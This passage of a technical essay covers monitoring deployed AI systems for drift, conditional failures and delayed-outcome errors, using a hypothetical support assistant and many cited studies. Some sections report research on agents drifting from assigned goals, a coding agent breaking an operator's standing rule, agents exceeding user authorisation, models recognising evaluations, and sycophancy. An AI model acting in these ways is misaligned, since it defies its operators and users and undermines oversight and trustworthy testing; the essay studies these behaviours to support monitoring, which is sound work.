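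The guarantee requires correct weights. It also requires that each new example not depend on the order of earlier examples, though it may depend on which examples they were. Prinster and colleagues added this second condition in a later version of their paper, after finding a counterexample with three observations, and report that it holds in the setting of their experiments. Live traffic could violate it if, for instance, a customer's next question depends on the last answer.

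### What no detection rule can do

Every rule in this section measures change from a baseline, so none can show that the baseline was acceptable. Suppose the assistant's failure rate had already drifted from 1% to 2% before the company began grading. The results would look the same as those of an assistant that had always failed 2% of the time. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when the earlier version of GPT-4o that it restored was also sycophantic. To find such a fault, the company needs a standard from outside the series, such as a maximum acceptable failure rate or stored answers from an earlier period.

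An alarm that comes soon after monitoring starts is similarly ambiguous. The assistant may be getting worse, or its results in the reference period may have been unusually good. More data can show whether the error rate is still rising, but not what it was before the first graded answer.

Very slow change also takes a long time to detect under any rule. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) considers a model whose expected error rises after a change, and finds that the expected delay of its method is longer the smaller the rise. For steady drift, the scaling is easy to work out. If the expected failure rate rises by $s$ a day and the company grades $n$ answers a day, the best possible signal-to-noise ratio after $m$ days is

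$$\text{SNR} = \sqrt{\frac{n\,s^2 m^3}{3\,p(1-p)}}$$

where $p$ is the baseline rate. The delay needed to reach a given ratio is therefore proportional to $s^{-2/3}$ and $n^{-1/3}$.

If fault (b) were ten times slower, at 0.01 percentage points a week, detection would take about 144 days instead of 31, even if the company redesigned its rule for the slower drift. By then, the failure rate would have risen by only 0.2 percentage points, but customers would have received about 15,000 additional failed answers, more than twice as many as with the faster drift. To halve the delay, the company would have to grade eight times as many answers, or 4,000 a day.

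## Testing for failures that occur only under certain conditions

A test can find a conditional failure only if the condition that triggers it occurs during the test. Suppose a share $q$ of test sessions meets the condition, and a share $r$ of those sessions then fails because of it. By the earlier formula for rare failures, with $p = qr$, the chance that $n$ independent sessions include at least one such failure is

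$$P = 1-(1-qr)^n$$

For any $q$ and $r$ above zero, this approaches 1 as the company adds sessions. If $q = 0$, it is $1-1^n = 0$ for every $n$.

In fault (c), sessions that customers resume after an hour's pause fail 30% of the time, and all others fail 2%. If the test program opens a new session for every question, $q$ is zero. After a million fresh sessions, the company would estimate the failure rate at between 1.97% and 2.03%, although the rate in live use was 2.84%. Running the same test every day or feeding its results into a control chart would not reveal the fault.

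Fifty resumed sessions are enough to detect the fault. The company should see about 15 failures if the fault is present and 1 if it is not. If it investigates whenever there are five or more failures, it will almost certainly detect the fault, with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. Detecting the same fault from a rise in the overall failure rate would take two samples of about 5,300 randomly chosen live sessions each, according to the two-sample formula used earlier for misrouting.

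The test has to reproduce the condition closely. The idle-session fault at Anthropic caused problems on later turns, so a tester who resumed a session and asked only one quick question could have missed it. Faking the pause with an altered timestamp may also fail if the server uses its own clock. Real pauses add only about an hour to the test, since all 50 sessions can pause at the same time.

### Conditions worth varying

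Operators deliberately design some systems to behave differently under different conditions. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains that ChatGPT blocked more content for minors and for people who were not logged in, and referred people in the US and the UK to different crisis lines. A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that sensitive conversations would go to reasoning models, so the topic of a message would affect which model answered it. A tester with one adult account in one country would see only some of these behaviors.

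The table lists conditions for the support assistant. The examples are invented unless they name a company.

| Condition | Variations to test | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Session length | 1, 10 and 40 messages | The assistant forgets an order number from the first message |
| Pauses | None, ten minutes, over an hour, overnight | Fault (c) |
| Language | Each language customers use, and a switch in mid-session | The search index has no German page on refunds |
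| Account type | Guest, standard, business | Business customers get the refund rules for consumers |
| Region and hardware | Each region and type of server | At Anthropic, a wrong setting corrupted output on TPU servers only |
| Load | Quiet and busy hours | Anthropic's compiler fault appeared at certain batch sizes |
| Calendar date | Month end, leap day, clock change | The assistant miscounts a refund window that runs into March |
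| Tool state | Working, slow, unavailable | The assistant invents a delivery date when the order database times out |
| Features in use | Each alone and in combination | At Anthropic, a display change hid the idle-session bug |

The company can set most of these conditions itself, but if it rents its model, it can't choose the provider's hardware or load. It can only spread its tests across different regions and hours and record where and when each one ran.

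### Conversations with several messages

Session length is one of the better-studied conditions. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the same tasks both in a single message and spread over several. They took 90 to 120 instructions for each of six tasks, such as writing code or solving arithmetic problems, and split each instruction into pieces. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user and revealed at most one piece per message. With ten attempts per instruction in each setting, the study produced more than 200,000 conversations.

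Scores fell by 39% on average when the user sent the instruction in pieces over several messages. When the user sent all the pieces in one message, the models kept 95% of their original score, so rewording the instruction as pieces explains little of the loss.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues compared the 90th- and 10th-percentile scores from a model's ten attempts at each instruction. The 90th-percentile score fell by only 16%, but the gap between them more than doubled, to about 50 points. At a temperature of zero, the gap was still about 30 points. The company therefore needs more repeats per task to measure multi-message sessions as precisely as single questions.

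Adding a second message was enough to widen the gap. In a smaller experiment with 31 complex instructions, GPT-4o's gap was 19 points with one message, 49 with two and 71 with eight. The users were simulated and wrote in English, and all contexts were under 20,000 tokens. Real customers rarely state their requirements one neat piece at a time, but they also misunderstand answers and give up, which the simulation leaves out.

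Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models fail because they misread what the user wants, not because they lack the ability to do the task. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) tests the effect of a conversation's length separately from the effect of changes to the request. Models scored 0.778 when the whole request came in one message, 0.734 in long conversations where the request stayed the same, and 0.469 in conversations with equally many turns where the user revised it. The company would therefore learn little from a 40-message test padded with small talk. It needs sessions in which the customer changes the delivery address and then changes it back.

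Newer models do somewhat better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test and found a drop of 33% instead of 39%, with some models losing only 10–20% on Python tasks. Training can reduce the loss much further. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), the small model Llama 3.1 8B rose from 44.7% to 71.7% on split instructions after it was trained to handle them. The effect of session length can differ a lot between models, so the company has to measure it again each time it replaces the model.

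Damage can also build up outside the conversation, in the documents a model edits. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models edit documents from 52 professional fields and then reverse each edit, for a total of 20 steps. Each step ran in a fresh session, but the document carried over. By the end, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had corrupted about 25% of the content.

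A two-step test would have predicted these results poorly. After two steps, GPT-5 had preserved 91.5% of the content and Kimi K2.5 had preserved 91.1%. After 20 steps, GPT-5 had preserved 48.3% and Kimi K2.5 had preserved 64.1%. Extrapolating from each model's initial rate of loss would have given about 41% for GPT-5 and 39% for Kimi K2.5, which puts them in the wrong order.

### Goals and safeguards in long sessions

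Several studies measure goal drift, here meaning an agent's departure from its assigned goal within one session. In *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), an agent managed a simulated investment fund for 30 steps. For example, its system prompt told it to maximize profits, while emails and news articles urged it to care about emissions. The drift score ran from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), relative to a run without such pressure. With a simple statement of the profit goal, four models averaged between 0.51 and 0.93 over 20 runs each. A more forceful instruction reduced drift significantly, and the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

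*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found practically no drift over 30 steps. The same models then took over a session in which the older GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. In a harder variant where the goal switched partway through, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the goal. The takeover test under pressure used a single recorded session from GPT-4o-mini, so another recording might have given different results.

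*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 12 requests in a row under a standing rule, while comments in the code contained arguments against it. One rule required the agent to rely on a stored login for speed instead of rechecking it each time. GPT-5 mini broke this rule in none of ten runs at the start and in all ten by the ninth request. Ten runs are few, but even with exact 95% bounds, the rate rose from at most 26% to at least 74%. The agent would have passed a compliance check on the first request. It drifted towards better security, which its operator might welcome, but it was still ignoring an instruction. Claude Haiku 4.5 never broke the same rule, and Grok Code Fast 1 broke it in one run of ten.

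The models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, and the two newer studies show large differences between models of similar age.

In August 2025 OpenAI described a similar weakening in live use, writing that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". For example, ChatGPT might correctly give a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicidal intent, but after many messages eventually give an answer that violated its safeguards. The post contains no failure rates, so it doesn't show how common the problem was.

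Later figures suggest improvement. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) claims that an update cut undesired responses by 65–80%, and The Decoder reports OpenAI's claim that the updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. OpenAI has since developed evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. It also reports that GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses improved by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm when the model was given summaries of earlier safety-relevant context. OpenAI made all these measurements itself, and a relative improvement does not show how often the safeguards still fail.

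### Stratified sampling

In stratified sampling, the company divides sessions into groups, called strata, and tests a set number from each. With 1,000 tests, it could run 950 fresh sessions and 50 resumed ones. Under fault (c), it would expect 19 failures in the first group and 15 in the second.

The raw failure rate would be 3.4%, which is too high because resumed sessions are 5% of the test but only 3% of live use. To correct for this, the company weights each stratum's failure rate $\hat{p}_h$ by its share of live traffic $W_h$:

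$$\hat{P} = \sum_h W_h\,\hat{p}_h = 0.97 \times 2\% + 0.03 \times 30\% = 2.84\%$$

Testing more resumed sessions does not make the company's estimate of the overall rate less precise. The standard error is 0.48 percentage points, compared with 0.53 for 1,000 sessions drawn at random. But more strata mean more chances of a false alarm. With 20 strata and the rule of five failures in 50, at least one stratum gives a false alarm in about 6% of rounds.

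An AI system's failure rate can depend on both the type of session and the point within it. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) analysed 449 sessions between older adults and a voice assistant, and labelled the turns in which the assistant strayed from how the session was supposed to go. In sessions on physical wellness, the share of such turns rose from 3% in the first tenth of the session to 38% in the seventh. In sessions about the person's past, it did not exceed 6% in any tenth. Grading only the opening of each session would have missed most of this difference. The rise isn't necessarily an effect of session length, because the middle of a wellness session may cover harder material than the beginning.

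If failures depend mainly on the condition, the company should test new conditions before repeating old ones. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) ran agents four times on each task and recorded violations, where an agent went beyond what the user had authorised. For the three models with the most violations, tasks with at least one violation had violations in about 83–86% of their runs. If a model had a 60% chance of a violation in every run, whatever the task, that figure would be only about 62%.

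Stratified sampling cannot cover a condition that nobody listed. It also requires too many sessions when the company wants a stratum for every combination of conditions. Eight conditions with three values each give 6,561 strata, or about 328,000 sessions at 50 sessions per stratum.

### Covering arrays

A covering array is a small set of tests that includes every combination of values for any two conditions, or any three in a stronger version. The table shows one for four conditions with three values each. There are 81 full combinations, but nine tests cover all 54 pairs of values.

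| Test | Session | Language | Account | Order database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fresh | English | Guest | Working |
| 2 | Fresh | German | Standard | Slow |
| 3 | Fresh | Spanish | Business | Unavailable |
| 4 | 40 messages | English | Standard | Unavailable |
| 5 | 40 messages | German | Business | Working |
| 6 | 40 messages | Spanish | Guest | Slow |
| 7 | Resumed | English | Business | Slow |
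| 8 | Resumed | German | Guest | Unavailable |
| 9 | Resumed | Spanish | Standard | Working |

The saving grows with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with three values each have 59,049 combinations, but 15 tests can cover every pair.

One run of each test may be enough for ordinary software, which usually behaves the same way every time. But the assistant fails in only 30% of resumed sessions, so a single run of test 9 would miss fault (c) 70% of the time. If the company runs each of the nine tests 20 times, for a total of 180 sessions, and investigates any test with three or more failures, a combination that fails 30% of the time has about a 96% chance of triggering an investigation. If nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm across the nine tests is about 6%.

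The pattern of failures also helps locate the cause. Under fault (c), tests 7, 8 and 9 should each fail about six times in 20, and they share only one value, the resumed session. If only test 9 fails, the cause could be any of several combinations, such as a resumed session in Spanish, and the company needs more tests to find out which.

Some combinations are impossible. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example in which constraints rule out two of 36 combinations, and lists programs that generate covering arrays, such as ACTS and PICT. If guests cannot resume a session, the company has to drop test 8, which is the only test with a German-speaking guest. The company should therefore have the program build a new array that respects the constraint.

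The method assumes, as *TestifAI* (2026) makes explicit, that most failures come from interactions between only a few conditions. The nine tests cover only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three conditions. If the assistant failed only for guests who resumed a session in Spanish, the tests would miss the failure.

The pairs that an array must cover depend on how the company defines its conditions, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) points out for tests of image-and-text models. Suppose long sessions fail after a pause, but only in German. If "long with a pause" is one value of a single session condition, the failure depends on two values and the array must include that combination. If length and pause are separate conditions, the failure depends on three values and the array may leave the combination out, although the array will probably be smaller.

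### Replaying recorded sessions

In session replay, the company records real sessions and runs them again on the current system. The recordings can contain combinations of events that no tester would have thought of, such as a customer pasting an Italian invoice into an English conversation, leaving for lunch and coming back with a different order number.

One way for the company to replay a session is to send the customer's recorded messages in order and let the assistant write new answers throughout. The assistant then has to deal with its own earlier mistakes, as in live use, but the customer's later messages may no longer fit. If the new assistant asks for an order number and the next recorded message is "Yes, that's right", the test itself may have caused any failure at that point.

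Alternatively, the company can keep the recorded answers up to a chosen point and have the assistant write only the next one. The conversation stays coherent, and the old and new systems answer from exactly the same history. But the old system wrote the earlier answers, and this can affect how the new one behaves. In takeover experiments by Menon and colleagues, models that kept to the goal in their own sessions drifted after inheriting another model's session. Such a failure is relevant if the company moves customers to a new model mid-session. Otherwise, the replay may reveal a weakness that customers would not encounter.

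For fault (c), the replay also has to preserve the pauses, because compressing a two-hour session into two minutes removes the trigger. If the replay queries the live order database, the orders may have changed since the recording, but if it uses stored answers, it can't detect new faults in the database.

Replay can't test conditions that are missing from the recordings. A random sample of 1,000 sessions should include about 30 resumed ones, but a condition that occurs in one session in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in it. Old recordings contain no examples of a feature that launched last week. Privacy rules may limit what the company can keep, and customers who refuse recording may use the assistant differently from those who accept it.

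### The test itself as a condition

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations could distinguish evaluation prompts from prompts typical of real use in all six models it examined. At the best layer, the classifier scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, repeating the test measures its behaviour in tests more precisely but does not show how it behaves elsewhere. Recognising a test does not necessarily change behaviour, however. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they stated that they were being tested.

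## Monitoring live use when correct answers arrive late or never

Live traffic includes conditions that testers did not list, and a model answering real customers cannot behave differently because it recognises a test. But live answers come without grades, so the support company may not learn until a month later that the assistant wrongly refused a refund, and it never learns whether most answers were correct. The company can look for changes in what customers ask, watch for signs of trouble such as complaints, estimate accuracy from the model's confidence, or have people grade a random sample of answers.

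### Tests for input drift

Changes in what customers ask are easy to detect. In the product-recall example, refund questions grow from 20% to 40% of requests and the failure rate rises from 2% to 3%. By the two-sample formula used for misrouting, the company needs about 80 questions from each period to detect the change in topics with 80% power, and a program can sort them by topic. To detect the rise in failures with the same power, it needs about 3,800 graded answers from each period.

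Topic counts miss changes within a topic, such as longer or angrier messages. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of testing whole inputs, using small images. The method that worked best overall has three steps:

1. Run the image classifier on old and new images and record the probability it gives to each of the $K$ possible labels. This reduces each image to $K$ numbers.
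2. For each label, measure the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new probabilities, $Z = \sup_z |F_{\text{old}}(z) - F_{\text{new}}(z)|$, and calculate a p-value.
3. Report a shift if the smallest p-value is below $0.05/K$. Dividing by $K$ compensates for running $K$ tests.

This method detected 47% of the artificial shifts tested, such as added noise and rotated images, when it had 100 new images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. When a shift affected only a tenth of the images, it detected 25%, 54% and 66%, respectively.

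Many alarms from such tests are correct but useless, because the shift does little or no harm. Rabanser and colleagues showed a classifier photographs of objects from angles it had not seen in training. The test detected the shift, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The test also found a shift between the official training and test images of a famous set of handwritten digits, because the sixes lean slightly differently in the two sets. More data makes this problem worse, because the test can then detect smaller shifts. With two full days of traffic, the support company has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refund questions from 20% to 20.5%, which adds only 0.025 percentage points to the failure rate.

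Rabanser and colleagues judge whether a shift is harmful by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, then having people label the inputs it most confidently classifies as new. If the original model does badly on those, the shift is probably harmful. This takes far fewer labels than grading everything, but it covers only the inputs least like the old ones, so it probably exaggerates the harm to an average user.

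Clinical researchers have adopted these tests because a patient's outcome may not be known for weeks. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) applied one to a model that predicts deaths in hospital, using records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. The test detected a shift when one hospital changed how often it ordered certain blood tests, and the model's performance fell for some groups of patients. It detected no shift when two hospitals upgraded another blood test. It also detected none for the COVID-19 pandemic as a whole, but a moving 14-day window revealed shifts in April 2020, during the first wave, which shows that a long comparison period can hide a short disturbance.

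Subasri and colleagues also simulated retraining the model whenever the test raised an alarm, and report that this raised the model's AUROC during the pandemic by 0.44 compared with leaving it alone. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A gain of 0.44 means the unchanged model scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing. Either the test missed a collapse when applied to the pandemic as a whole, or the 0.44 is not an ordinary difference in AUROC.

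Other monitors combine several kinds of input. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes CheXstray, a monitor for chest X-rays that merges information about how the hospital took the image, features of the image and the model's predicted probabilities into a single drift score. A combined score can detect more kinds of change, but it doesn't show by itself which kind has occurred.

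### Why inputs alone cannot reveal concept drift

Suppose a company cuts its refund window from 30 days to 14 without updating the AI assistant that tells customers whether they can still return an item.

| Time since purchase | Share of questions | Assistant's answer | Correct answer before | Correct answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 50% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 20 days | 30% | Yes | Yes | No |
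| 40 days | 20% | No | No | No |

The failure rate on these questions jumps from 0% to 30%, but the questions and the assistant's answers are the same as before. In symbols, the failure rate is

$$\sum_x p(x)\,P(y \neq f(x) \mid x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the share of question $x$, $f(x)$ is the assistant's answer and $y$ is the correct one. An input-drift test sees only $p(x)$, and a test that also reads the answers sees $f(x)$. Neither has changed. Any alarm rule based on these two alone will go off exactly as often as it would have if the refund window had stayed at 30 days, so its power equals its false-alarm rate. More data or a cleverer test cannot help. The company has to get some information about $y$, for example from a grader who knows the new rule.

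Steady data does not guarantee steady accuracy either. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) simulated how four common types of predictive model, from linear regression to a neural network, age. They chose 32 datasets without abrupt changes, covering weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. They trained each model on one year of data, tested its predictions for randomly chosen later dates, and divided its mean squared error on those dates by its error at the start.

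Vela and colleagues observed degradation in 91% of cases, or 116 or 117 of the 128 combinations of four model types and 32 datasets. This does not mean that 91% of AI systems in use get worse. The combinations are far from independent, since fifteen of the datasets are for airports and eleven are for share prices, and none involves a language model. The paper gives no threshold for how much the error had to grow to count as degradation. In a separate analysis, a model counts as accurate until its error doubles, but Vela and colleagues do not say that they used this rule for the 91%.

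The comparisons between models are more useful. On one dataset, a neural network was accurate for about a year and then deteriorated sharply, while linear regression trained on the same data remained accurate. An input-drift test would have given the same result for both, because it measures changes in the input data, not their effect on a particular model's accuracy. In other cases the typical error barely changed but the spread widened, so an average would not have shown the growing number of very bad predictions.

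### Complaints, retries and other proxies

A proxy is a measure that the company can collect immediately and that tends to change when answers get worse, such as how often customers complain, rephrase the same question, ask for a human or leave. Unlike an input-drift test, these proxies can reveal concept drift, since a customer who was promised a refund will object when it doesn't arrive.

Suppose customers complain about 10% of failed answers and 0.5% of good ones. The company gets about 690 complaints a day at a failure rate of 2%, and about 785 at 3%. The daily count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 26, so the company would probably notice the increase within a day or two without grading any answers.

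But a more prominent feedback button that made everyone 14% more likely to complain would produce the same increase. A price rise that annoyed customers might do so too. Retries are also hard to interpret, because they go up when customers ask harder questions and can go down when frustrated customers give up. Comparing customers who see the old and new versions of the button on the same day would show how much of a rise the button causes.

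Proxies miss small faults and faults that users don't mind. The misrouting in fault (a) adds only about six complaints a day to the 690. A customer who gets a wrong but plausible answer may never discover the mistake, and when OpenAI's GPT-4o became sycophantic, users rated the flattering answers more highly. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, which discusses letting AI clear X-rays without a radiologist, warns against relying on incident reports because hospitals report few problems with medical devices.

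### Estimating accuracy from confidence

If a model's confidence is calibrated, then answers to which it gives a 90% chance of being right are right 90% of the time. The company can then estimate accuracy on $n$ ungraded answers by averaging the confidence values $c_i$:

$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

Suppose the assistant's average confidence is 99% on account questions and 94% on refund questions, and both figures match its real accuracy. After the recall, its overall average falls from 98% to 97%, so the company correctly estimates the new failure rate as 3% without grading any new answers. A simpler version uses a confidence cut-off. Since 2% of the company's graded answers fail, it sets the cut-off so that 2% of them score below it, then counts how many live answers do.

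Both versions assume that the link between confidence and accuracy stays the same. Experience with older medical models suggests that it often weakens. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on each of the next nine years. The models continued to rank patients about equally well, with an AUROC of around 0.75, but they came to overestimate the risk. The overestimate grew over time for the regression models and stayed small for the random forest and the neural network. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports that the share of patients who developed acute kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the same period.

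That paper also describes a more extreme case. EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, was tested on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011.

| Period | Average predicted risk | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the study | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| End of the study | 7.6% | 2.8% |

A hospital that relied on the average prediction would have concluded that heart surgery was becoming more dangerous, even though deaths had fallen by nearly a third.

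Poor calibration does not always matter in practice. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* measured ranking and calibration over several years. Ranking was stable. Calibration shifted for the delirium and sepsis models, but this did not affect how useful they were for clinical decisions. AUROC, a measure of ranking, depends only on the order of the predictions, so it can't detect a model that doubles every patient's predicted risk. A monitor that estimates accuracy from confidence needs a separate calibration check, which requires graded cases.

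Language models are harder to monitor this way because their token probabilities measure confidence in the wording. The model that worded Feynman's birthplace in two ways split its probability between the two phrasings, though both answers were correct. The company therefore has to use graded answers to convert token probabilities into a chance of being right, and repeat this whenever the model changes. Even then, confidence doesn't reveal the cut in the refund window, because the assistant gives "30 days" the same probability as before. An unannounced update can also cause a false alarm by lowering the model's confidence in answers that are still correct.

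### Grading a random sample

Random grading is the only one of these methods that measures live failures directly. It can detect a change from any cause if the grader recognises the failure and the sample is large enough. The alarm rules for slow drift determine the rate of false alarms, but a new or stricter grader can cause more.

The sample has to come from all answers, not only those that customers complain about. In the example above, 200 of the 690 complaints each day concern real failures. A company that graded only the 690 answers that drew complaints would find a failure rate of 29% and miss 1,800 of the day's 2,000 failures.

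Grading 500 answers a day by hand, at five minutes each, takes about 42 hours of work a day. A model can grade more cheaply, but it can't apply the new refund rule unless someone supplies it. Even 500 answers a day are far too few to detect a fault like the misrouting. The chest X-ray paper proposes that radiologists read a random selection of the images the AI classifies as normal. If the AI rarely misses an abnormality, they may have to read thousands of images to find one it missed.

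Graders may also defer to the machine, which is called automation bias. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* applied control-chart rules to AI outlines of body structures used in planning radiotherapy, which experts check before treatment. Across the whole department, the rules detected only one shift that the study could link to automation bias or a change in the data, in the outlines of the upper arm bone. The paper suggests tracking each user separately, which would make it easier to notice one person who had stopped checking carefully. The support company can reduce automation bias by having some graders write their own answer before they see the assistant's.

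*TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate clinical AI, points out that a stable average can also hide a decline in one group. If 5% of customers write in German and their failure rate rises from 2% to 10% while everyone else's stays at 2%, the overall rate rises only to 2.4%. The company could grade extra German answers and reweight the results, as in stratified sampling.

Few organisations do all of this. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national survey in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those had no continuous drift detection.

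When correct answers arrive late, the wait adds to the detection delay. A model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days cannot be fully graded for 30 days, so if fault (b) affected it, the average detection delay would rise from about 31 days to about 61. A monitor that counts "not readmitted yet" as "not readmitted" will also make recent patients look healthier than earlier ones, so it should leave out everyone discharged in the last 30 days.

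### When a warning changes the outcome

Delayed outcomes can also give a misleading measure of a model's accuracy, because people act on its predictions. Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would become seriously ill without treatment. Staff treat all 100, and the treatment prevents half of those cases, so only 20 become ill. The share of warnings that seem correct falls from 40% to 20%, even though the model was right about all 40, and it would fall further if the treatment worked better.

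Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When the model's warnings raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the measured share of warnings that were correct was about 65% below its true value, and measured sensitivity (the share of real cases that the model catches) was about 40% below. A hospital that trusted these figures might retrain or abandon a model that was helping patients.

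They also propose a correction. If $P(D \mid A)$ is the share of flagged patients who become ill, $P(A)$ is the share flagged and $E$ is the model's effect on the overall rate of illness, then the share of correct warnings without any extra treatment would have been

$$P(D \mid A) - \frac{E}{P(A)}$$

In the example, the warnings prevented 20 illnesses among 1,000 patients, so $E$ is −2 percentage points. The formula gives $20\% + 2\%/0.1 = 40\%$, the correct figure. But the hospital never sees the prevented illnesses, so it has to estimate $E$ from how many more patients received the treatment and how well the treatment works. If it believes the treatment prevents only a third of cases, it will calculate that 30 of the 100 would have become ill and conclude that the model has got worse.

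Researchers have proposed several other ways to deal with the problem:

| Correction | Main assumption | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold warnings from randomly chosen patients | Staff treat these patients as they would without the model | Some patients miss a useful warning |
| Monitor only untreated patients | Untreated patients are comparable to treated ones with the same predicted risk, or differ from them by a constant amount | Few high-risk patients remain untreated |
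| Add treatment to the model as an input | The model includes every factor that affects both treatment and outcome | The model may learn that treatment is a sign of danger |
| Estimate the treatment's effect and correct for it | The hospital has recorded every such factor, and the model influences staff only through warnings | Nobody can test whether an important factor is missing |
| Track patients' health instead of the model's accuracy | A decline in the model would show up in patients' health | Seasons and other changes in care also affect health |

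Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, developed the method that monitors only untreated patients. It compares untreated patients with the same predicted risk over time. Tracking the average error across the whole untreated group isn't enough, because staff treat most high-risk patients and those left are mostly low-risk. Suppose doctors tend to leave healthier patients untreated, so that among patients with a predicted risk of 30%, only 25% of the untreated become ill. If this later rises to 35%, the hospital can conclude that the risk for all patients with that prediction has risen by 10 percentage points, as long as the doctors' selection has the same effect as before.

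That condition may fail as doctors learn to trust the model. Growing trust also reduces the amount of data, and the 2022 paper simulates how too much trust can delay the detection of a decline. On real records, the method raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic for a fixed model that predicts nausea after surgery. A continually retrained version remained well calibrated.

A hospital also has to decide which standard its monitor should check. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares three standards for a model that predicts readmission. A hospital could require that predictions be correct often enough on average, that they be correct often enough in each of several named groups, or that the predicted risk not be too extreme for any type of patient. Stricter standards can detect problems sooner,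 but their alarms are harder to interpret. An alarm under the strictest standard may concern a very small group, or may mean that the model was badly calibrated from the start.

Feng and colleagues warn that predictions for patients the model does not flag can look better than they are, while Ansari and colleagues calculate that these predictions are unaffected. They disagree because they measure different things. Ansari and colleagues compare the results with what would have happened without the model, and they assume that unflagged patients get the same care either way. Feng and colleagues want the accuracy the model would have if every patient received the same treatment, but doctors treat some unflagged patients for reasons of their own.

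If the support company's assistant passes uncertain refund questions to staff, the customer gets a correct answer and the warning looks unnecessary. But the company can store the assistant's unsent draft and grade it later to see whether the warning was justified. A hospital can't make the same check, because it can never observe what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment.

Live monitoring can still make a change in who uses a customer-service assistant look like an improvement in the assistant. If customers learn that it handles refunds badly and start to phone instead, the live failure rate could fall from 2% to 1% even though the assistant is no better.

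### Privacy limits

Every method that involves reading customers' messages raises privacy questions. Privacy rules slowed Anthropic's investigation in 2025, and participants in NIST's workshops asked how to check a system's reliability from its logs without exposing users. Rao and colleagues add that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers can also prevent sharing. Even after names are removed, the times and details of a user's activity may identify them.

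Some monitoring tools publish only totals, which creates a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off", a phrase Rao and colleagues quote from another study. Subasri and colleagues, for example, hid every count of ten or fewer patients. Under the same rule, the support company could miss fault (a) entirely. The affected servers produce about 80 failed answers a day, and if these were spread evenly over 20 topics, each count would be four and the report would hide them all.

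Consent can also bias the sample. Suppose 30% of customers refuse to let graders read their messages, and the assistant fails on 4% of their requests, because they tend to have more sensitive problems, but only 2% of everyone else's. The company will measure a 2% failure rate when the true rate is 2.6%. The company can partly check for this by comparing complaint rates in the two groups, which doesn't require anyone to read the conversations.

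### Tracing an alarm

A company that runs a fixed test set and also grades live answers can compare the two results to narrow down the cause of an alarm.

| Fixed test set | Graded live answers | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | A change in the system, or a stricter grader |
| Unchanged | Worse | Input drift, concept drift or a conditional failure |
| Worse | Unchanged | A grading fault, outdated reference answers or changed test settings |
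| Unchanged | Unchanged, but complaints rise | A change in who complains, or a fault that graders do not recognise |

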